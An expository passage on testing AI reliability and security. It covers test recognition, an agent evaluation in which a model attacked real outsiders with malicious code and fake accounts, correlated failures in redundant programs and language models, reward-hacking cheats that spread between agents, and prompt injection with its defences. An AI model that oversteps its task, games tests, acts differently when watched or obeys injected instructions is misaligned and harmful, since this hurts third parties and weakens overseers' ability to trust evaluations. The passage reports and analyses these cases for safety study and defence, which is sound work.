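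In a selection diagram, recognition is a variable between the setting and the behaviour, with an S-node pointing into it because the model recognises a test far more often in the laboratory than in use. Reweighting might correct for this if testers knew which tests the model had recognised. They could discard those and use the rest, though they would have to run ten times as many. They would also have to assume that the unrecognised tests were otherwise typical, which may be false if, say, the simplest tasks are also the least suspicious. A greater obstacle is that nobody can observe recognition directly. A model may mention in its written reasoning that it seems to be in a test, but it can also recognise one without writing anything about it.

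### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how hard it is to work out how a model understands its situation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a routine evaluation of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unauthorised actions against outside people or organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

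The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its normal practice at the time, and that the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, according to a later analysis by AISI (2026). The attempt did no real-world harm.

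At first, the researchers did not know how far the agent had taken all this for fiction, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore recreated the evaluation in simulations and studied what the model did, how it reasoned, and how it answered questions about the limits of its task. Their main findings were:

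- Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.
- It often attacked in situations where, when someone asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.
- Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

In some of the replays, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI found that this did not lower the rate of attacks.

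If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought its targets were fictional, that information should have changed its behaviour. The model may have discounted what it was told, since a test can contain false statements. Alternatively, its remarks about a simulation may have accompanied the attack without causing it. Its answers to direct questions count against the first explanation, although a model might answer a question about harm without applying the answer to what it does next. Under either explanation, a tester cannot tell from the model's reasoning which runs it recognised as tests.

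In this incident, the model misbehaved while treating the situation as a test in its reasoning. Recognising a test therefore does not always make a model look safer than it is, although people usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, rather than dismiss it as play-acting, even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. The incident supports this recommendation because the attack reached a real person. Play-acting is a better excuse in some separate incidents that Anthropic has described, in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

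Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays and more often said that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations can produce the same figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model attacks in 20% of runs and a new one in 2%. Training may have reduced the tendency to attack tenfold. Or the new model may recognise 90% of the tests, never attack in those, and still attack in 20% of the rest. Testers can distinguish the two explanations by varying how recognisable the test is, while keeping the task the same, and checking whether the attack rate changes.

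Test recognition undermines clean results more than bad ones. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. That finding is useful even if the model recognised some of the simulations, because it shows that the model can carry out such attacks and sometimes will without being instructed to.

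### Volkswagen's emissions software

Ordinary software can detect tests too. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests, using signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

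Regulators had tested these cars for years, but repeating the same laboratory test would never have exposed them, because the software detected it almost every time. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit.

The lesson that a program behaves in use as it did in testing already failed for conventional software when someone wrote the program to detect the test, as Volkswagen's engineers did for emissions tests. Investigators could look for the detection in the code, prosecutors could ask who had ordered it, and a repair could remove it. A language model may come to behave differently in tests without its developers intending it. Training on text about AI evaluations can teach a model what they look like, and training that rewards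 good behaviour mainly in test-like situations can teach it to behave well mainly there. No line of code contains the result, so an honest developer may not know about it.

The road test carries over to language models better than the code search does. It worked because the researchers measured the cars under conditions that the software did not identify as a test, and evaluators can try to do the same with language models.

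### Making tests informative again

The simplest remedy is to make tests look more like real work. In a 2025 study of three Claude models, AISI found that a more realistic set-up made the models less likely to consider that they might be in a test. The refund company could go further and replay last month's questions, which would also give it a sample from the right operational profile.

An agent is harder to fool because it can inspect its environment. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. AISI also reported that month that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that the models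 behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Realism also conflicts with containment. The live internet connection that made the July 2026 evaluation more realistic also allowed Mythos 5 to reach a stranger's software project. AISI no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default. This protects outsiders but makes the tests easier to tell from real work.

Monitoring after release avoids the problem of imitation because the inputs are real. It also quickly covers many cases. A service that handles a million requests a day could, after one day without a failure, put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in a million. But this holds only if the monitor detects every failure. If it detects only a tenth of them, a true rate of 1% is measured as 0.1%, the same kind of error that test recognition causes. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications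 like those of Mythos 5 could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept them. A company can estimate how many failures its monitor misses by planting some, as with the alarm in a staged release.

Pan and colleagues point out a more basic gap, which is that operators seldom record how much a system has been used. Without the number of requests or hours of use, nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents. Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable for a wrong answer about refunds but not for a harm so severe that one case is too many. Such harms are often too rare for any feasible benchmark to rule out, so developers need a safety argument that rests on more than test results.

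A third approach is to look inside the model. A network produces many intermediate numbers as it processes a text, and researchers can search them for patterns that appear only when the text describes a test. If they find one, they can suppress it and run the evaluation again. This lets them control whether the model recognises the test instead of guessing from what it writes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

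An increase like that suggests that recognition had been hiding part of the problem. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing a pattern may also impair the model in other ways. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns of the same size. If behaviour does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may behave equally well outside tests or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern. Kaur's advice about red-team campaigns applies here too. Researchers can train a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, then measure how often their method exposes it. Until they know that, they cannot say how far to trust a clean result.

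## Redundancy: several versions, several layers

Testing can show that a program fails less than once in a thousand runs, but not that it fails less than once in a billion. Engineers hoped to close that gap by combining several imperfect programs, much as they fit machines with spare parts that wear out at different times. An identical copy of a program does not help, as Ariane 5's identical backup unit showed.

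In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write N different programs from the same specification. All of them run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Suppose that each of three programs fails on a fraction p of inputs, and that one program's failure tells us nothing about whether the others will fail. Any given pair then fails together with probability `p²`. There are three pairs, so the majority fails with probability:

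`3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²`

If each program fails independently once in a thousand runs, a majority vote among three fails about three times in a million runs, and a majority vote among five about once in a hundred million.

By the mid-1980s, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some people concluded that the individual programs need not be very good, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. Both the A310's design and these proposals relied on the programs failing independently, which nobody had properly tested.

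### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests went on to a million more, and a trusted reference program supplied the correct answers.

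Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been only about 126, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

This is common-mode failure, in which several components fail on the same input for the same reason. Here, different people made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at a computer's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Separating the teams did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia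 and one from California failed together on 325 inputs.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* to correct what they considered inaccurate accounts of it. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) raises a subtler problem with the missile task, which it describes as something of a worst case. The task's specification combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition often changes nothing because another condition is true anyway. The same inputs hide or expose errors in every program, which makes failures coincide even when the mistakes are unrelated.

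Experiments with little of this masking still found dependence. In a NASA study of 20 programs for aircraft sensors, groups of three failed on average only four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, with better programs and fewer shared faults, the factor was about 13. Knight and Leveson had argued that engineers could not calculate the benefit of N-version programming by assuming independence. They did not claim that it was useless, and they warned against reading too much into one small application.

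### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programmers who never meet should still fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability `θ(x)²`. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

`P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)`

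The average of θ is p, and its variance, `Var(θ)`, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that both programs fail together is greater than `p²`, however carefully the teams are kept apart.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. In each column below, a single program fails 1,000 times per million inputs on average, and only the spread of difficulty differs.

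| Programs voting | All inputs equally hard | 1 input in 100 defeats 10% of programs | 1 input in 600 defeats 60% of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 280 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 86 | 1,138 |

When a few inputs each cause a minority of programs to fail, voting helps, but far less than it would if the programs failed independently. But when most programs fail on an input, voting makes failure on that input more likely, because the majority is usually wrong. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee considered realistic, five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, where five would have been enough with independent failures.

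Engineers also cannot establish by experiment that a particular set of very reliable programs is an exception. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability aircraft need, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that the programs fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

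The claim that failure probabilities multiply was therefore false for conventional software before anyone applied it to AI. Voting among versions does usually help, but by a modest factor that depends on the task and the programmers. That factor may differ for language models. They learn from much the same text, so they could share more mistakes than people do, and we can find out how many only by collecting data from the models.

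### The missile problem, forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed.

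Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115.36 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the dependence because one poor program failed 10,469 times and would often have overlapped with others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs, there were joint failures on 419 inputs, against about five expected under independence. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

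Most of these failures came from one geometric error. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. If the points lie almost on a line, the circle through them is very large, although a smaller circle drawn around the two outermost points would contain all three. Some programs by a Gemini model also replaced one comparison of angles with another that is equivalent only in exact arithmetic, a mistake much like the students' error with cosines.

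Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios. The average number of failures per million fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio. They do not calculate what independence would have given, but the formula for three versions puts an upper limit on it:

`3 × (387.44 / 1,000,000)² ≈ 0.45 per million`

Voting therefore reduced failures about threefold, when the simple model promises a reduction of more than 850-fold.

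Much of that threefold gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for over half of the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures per million. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, and another 300 tests would very probably have exposed it, so more testing could have achieved some of what voting did. No trio failed more than 419 times, so voting did protect against the worst program, but it could not correct the circle error when two of the three programs contained it.

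In July, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reported a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a majority vote of three and 0.91 for a majority vote of five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%.

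Changing the programming language had only a modest effect on how often programs failed together, and asking the models for unconventional solutions had almost no effect. The choice of models mattered much more. Programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where designers most want a second version to help.

### When one model checks another

Developers now use language models to review code, grade answers and monitor agents. A reviewer is a second layer rather than a second version, but it depends on independence in the same way. If a model makes an error in 5% of cases and its reviewer misses 10% of errors in general, errors get through in 0.5% of cases only if the reviewer spots this model's errors as reliably as it spots others.

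*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and found the same trend in 130 models. The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on the right answer to 81% of questions.

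Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option may be especially tempting, or the official answer may be mistaken, in which case good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend. However, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study made errors less similar to those of other models. Multiple-choice questions and programs may differ in this respect, so it would be unwise to assume that better models are always less useful for redundancy.

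Shared errors predictably distort a model's judgement of other models. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it passes wrong answers that it would have given itself and fails right answers when it has made a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Judges favoured similar models even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

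Developers can measure how much a particular reviewer suffers from this. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts Eckhardt and Lee's formula to a model that writes software and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the checker tends to miss the kinds of flaw that the writer tends to produce. Ghanem proposes a simple ratio:

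`ρ = miss rate on the writer's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from elsewhere`

Suppose that a reviewer misses 10% of the faults that engineers plant in some code, but 40% of the faults that the coding model made. The second miss rate is 4 times the first. If 5% of the model's work is faulty, then 2% of cases go wrong unnoticed, instead of the 0.5% that the lower rate would predict. Testing an alarm or a monitor with planted failures measures only the lower rate. To measure the higher one, people have to search a sample of the model's work for faults that the reviewer missed, which is slow, and repeat the search whenever the coding model or the reviewer changes.

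A method that needs fewer resources may help in choosing which models to combine. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended requests and compressed them in pairs, much as a computer compresses files. If two replies take up much less space together than separately, they share patterns. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou found that models whose replies shared fewer patterns also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

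The relationship and the benefit were both modest. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. Choosing for diversity therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten, and it required no test questions. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for agents that use tools and exchange messages.

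### When one failure causes another

Knight and Leveson's students could not see each other's programs, but AI agents that work in a team often read each other's work, so one agent's failure can cause another's. Adding agents may therefore increase the number of failures.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in November with programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could leave the test failing, report it, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code to produce the answer the test expected. One OpenAI model, working alone, cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work.

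Those records came from live teams, so some problems might have tempted every agent to cheat, regardless of earlier cheats. Vaid therefore also varied the record deliberately. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for one model and from 17% to 58% for another, which shows that the earlier cheat helped cause the later ones. The agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, or they may have learned a method they had not thought of. Both probably contributed, because agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it.

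The experiments also included a second layer, an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but agents could still copy the cheats it rejected. Of 172 agents, 59 cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Ordinary software around the agents could keep rejected work out of the record. This would probably help, though the team would lose anything useful in that work.

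In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12%. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, warnings worked much less well, and 82% of agents still cheated.

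Cheating does not always spread. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. All the tasks were of one kind, so the percentages may not apply to other work. But they show that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will misbehave in a team.

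### A check of a different kind

Redundancy still helps with learned systems, and combining models from different developers usually helps more than repeating one model. But the gain has been far too small to turn ordinary reliability into the extreme reliability a critical system needs, and developers have to measure it for the specific models they combine. A check that works differently from the system it checks is more promising.

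Programs built by different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes two programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system in which some faults could never cause a joint failure. These faults could only make one program give a 1 instead of a 0 and the other a 0 instead of a 1, so the two could not both be wrong on the same input. A system that shuts down whenever two such programs disagree would catch every error of this kind.

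Ordinary code that checks a chatbot's refund terms against a database also works differently from the chatbot. A second language model reviewing the replies might make the same mistake as the chatbot, but the code did not learn from the same text and is unaffected by persuasive wording. Ghanem makes the same case for code analysers and mathematical proofs. Limits on an agent's permissions are also a different kind of check from another model's review. A human reviewer may be too, but less so after reading the model's assessment, so it is better for staff to judge a sample of replies before seeing that assessment.

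These checks cover only what someone has thought to specify. The code can compare an amount with the database, but it cannot tell whether the chatbot was rude or misunderstood the question. It also relies on the database being right. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the entry, the chatbot will still say 30 days and the code will accept it, as will any further check that uses the same database.

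## Keeping instructions apart from data, and limiting permissions

A refund chatbot reads whatever customers send it, which may include instructions to the chatbot. Websites had a similar problem when programmers began putting visitors' text into database commands. Engineers learned to keep instructions apart from data and to give each component only the permissions its task requires (least privilege). Nobody has found a reliable way to separate instructions from data within a language model. Limits on permissions transfer much better because ordinary software around the model can enforce them.

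### How a database keeps commands and data apart

Many websites store their records in a database and query it with commands in a language named SQL. Suppose that a shop's staff look up orders by surname. A programmer can build the command by pasting the surname between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This returns every order from a customer named Smith. But a customer named O'Brien causes trouble:

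`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, tries to read the rest of the customer's name as more of the command, and reports an error. Part of the name has accidentally been treated as code. In an SQL injection attack, someone does this deliberately by entering text that completes a valid command, such as one that returns every customer's orders.

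The programmer could try to block suspicious text, but that might turn away O'Brien and still miss attacks that nobody had thought of. A parameterised query works better because the database receives the command and the data separately:

1. The program sends the command with a gap in it: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database's parser, which works out the grammar of commands, turns this into a fixed plan: compare each surname with one value and return the matches.
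3. The program sends the surname, and the database puts it in the gap.

The database parses a parameterised query before it receives the customer's surname, so the surname can't change what the query does. If someone types a command into the search box, the database just searches for a customer with that text as their surname. This works for any text, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

This lesson held for conventional software, although programmers were slow to apply it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recalls that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the attacks are now rare on websites.

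### Why a prompt has no gap to fill

Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. In David C's example, a recruiter's system prompts a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for interview. If the model complies, the applicant's data has become a command, much as O'Brien's apostrophe did.

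David C thinks this resemblance is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure exists. A language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and repeatedly predicts the next token. It has no parser that processes the instructions before the CV arrives. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions, or add an attack detector, but these measures all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Blocking known phrases helps least, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

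Other researchers stress what SQL injection and prompt injection have in common. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, put them in the same class. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe prompt injection as the newest in a family of attacks in which commands and data share a channel. They also explain that the defense against SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, because SQL has a formal grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data, and ordinary language has no such grammar.

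In chat systems, ordinary code adds special markers to the input to show where a user's message ends and a document begins. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that well-written code prevents a document from being marked as a user's message. But a model can still follow an instruction in a correctly marked document, whereas a database cannot execute a value inserted into a parameterized query. The model has no equivalent of the database's parser to enforce the boundary. Training the model to respect the markers is a different mechanism, and developers have to measure how reliable it is.

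### A claimed proof of impossibility

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that perfect prevention is impossible. Their result concerns systems with three features:

- The same network processes trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same way.
- No tamper-proof mechanism keeps the two apart.
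- The network itself makes the security decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool.

Most chatbots and many agents fit this description. The property that Pant and colleagues want from such a system is that untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same security decisions. If s stands for the trusted instructions, u and u′ for two texts with the same meaning, and D for the probabilities of the possible decisions, then the property requires:

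`D(s, u) = D(s, u′)`

For example, a model that refuses a request written in plain English should be just as likely to refuse it when someone adds a string of meaningless characters to the end.

The argument that no training can guarantee this has three steps:

1. The network cannot always tell where text came from. A given token has the same initial representation whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Let T measure how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible guess about the source is wrong with probability `(1 − T) / 2`.
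2. Untrusted text influences the decisions, since a model that paid no attention to the CV could not score it.
3. A text has endlessly many equivalent wordings, and training can cover only some of them. Good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The third step is correct, but it applies to anything that people know only from examples, including a conventional program that has passed its tests. Pant and colleagues then infer "the decisions are not equal" from "training cannot guarantee that the decisions are equal", which does not follow. A model that refused every request and never used a tool would satisfy the property, even if its developers had trained it on only a few examples. Such a model would be useless, but it means the proof does not show that every model it covers has a flaw.

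The first step also rests on an unconfirmed assumption. The network reads tokens in context, and their position and surrounding text may reveal their source. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains after the network has used this information. They measured a statistical distance between system prompts and users' messages inside a small Llama model, and found that it rose in the early layers and fell again later. But that kind of distance can be small even between groups that don't overlap at all, so the measurement doesn't show that any overlap remains.

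This property also differs from safety against prompt injection. A model that obeyed every injected command, however it was worded, would satisfy the property because it would treat equivalent texts equally. But if a change of wording lowered a model's chance of refusing an attack from 99.99% to 99.98%, that model would violate it. In a small experiment by Pant and colleagues, two models refused all five injected requests, though the wording and length of their replies changed. They acknowledge that these changes do not violate their property.

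The paper's useful but modest result is that developers cannot get a guarantee from training examples alone. It leaves open whether someone could get one by analysing the finished weights, and it does not cover designs that use separate networks for instructions and data, block the flow of information between them, or leave security decisions to outside software. Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE, an experimental design that gives tokens from data a different representation from the start. That representation would mark where each token came from, but the network would still have to learn to use that information.

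### Training models to resist

Developers can still make attacks much less likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues train a model to respond to a text containing an injected instruction as the original model responds to the same text without it. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, also rewarded the right response, but it kept the model close to its original behaviour on injected texts, which was often to obey the injection. Chen and colleagues also train the model on stronger attacks, using an automated attacker to search for wordings that work against it.

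In tests that allowed 800 attempts per task, attacks succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The most successful of three attack methods that adapt to their target succeeded on 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary abilities did not drop noticeably. This is a large improvement with little downside for users, although adversarial training takes a lot of computing.

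Earlier defences also looked good at first. Narisetty and colleagues report that researchers tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used a fixed set of attacks, while the later attackers knew the defence and adapted to it. Chen and colleagues tested against adaptive attackers from the start, so their figures deserve more trust. But they used the attack methods of 2026, and their main tests assume that attackers cannot inspect the model's weights, which Chen and colleagues have published.

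Persistence matters as well as skill. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, the success rate in one set of coding tests rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always succeed:

`1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%`

The actual figure is lower, which suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while in others an early attempt succeeds. This is somewhat reassuring for a company whose system is in the first group, but an attacker can send the same email to many companies and needs only one to be vulnerable.

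### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection with the confused deputy problem rather than with SQL injection. A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose an office's print service can read every file because it prints documents for everyone. An employee who may not open the payroll file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permissions, it prints the file.

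Programmers can fix the print service by making it check the employee's permissions instead of its own. This works because each request includes the name of the employee who made it. But when a language model asks to read a file, nobody can be sure whether the request comes from the user's instruction or from a sentence in an email. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage that a confused model can do.

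One simple rule is that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A refund chatbot that opens a customer's email could then do only what the customer can already do, such as look up their own orders and apply for a refund. The customer could still trick the chatbot but would gain nothing by it.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege among the principles of computer security in 1975. It matters for AI because how much harm an attack does depends on the system's permissions as well as on the attack itself. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

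### Making the plan before opening the email

Simple limits are often too crude, since an agent may need to read strangers' emails and also send messages on its user's behalf. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed a system named CaMeL for such tasks, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the latest price list to the supplier who emailed this morning. A design of this kind works as follows:

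1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the reply address, fetch the price list and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which can read text but cannot use any tools.
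4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may see it.
5. Before every action, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules, for example that price lists may go only to registered suppliers.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list too. The privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email, so the instruction cannot add a step. The same order protects a database, where the parser finishes before the surname arrives. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return a criminal's address instead of the supplier's, but the interpreter would then refuse to send the price list there.

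CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no injection of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. Its models also took in and produced almost three times as much text, which makes CaMeL slower and more expensive.

Some harms don't involve those kinds of attack. An email can lead the quarantined model to write a false summary, and the employee may believe it. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that their own system can leak private information indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error. The labels can also be wrong. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, the system will treat that text as trusted.

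### Passing on numbers instead of sentences

A plan sometimes must depend on what the untrusted text contains. For example, an agent cannot decide how to fix a bug if the privileged model receives no information from the bug report. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send information to the privileged one, but only in forms that cannot express an instruction. It may send whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, and ordinary software rejects anything else.

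In an agent that shops online, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. A review that orders the agent to leave the page can therefore affect the privileged model only through these numbers.

Fixing bugs takes more work:

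1. The quarantined model reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns a category of bug, file numbers, line numbers and the likely role of each passage.
2. A planning model, which never sees the report, examines those places in a clean copy of the code and writes three plans.
3. Another quarantined model compares the plans with the report and returns the number of the best one.
4. The privileged model carries out that plan.

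Jacob and colleagues built an undefended and a defended agent for each of three tasks and measured how often an injected instruction succeeded. They measured task completion separately, without any attack.

| Task | What the privileged model learns from untrusted text | Attacks that succeed, undefended → defended | Tasks completed, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Scores from reviews | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
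| Arranging meetings | Possible times from a fixed list | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
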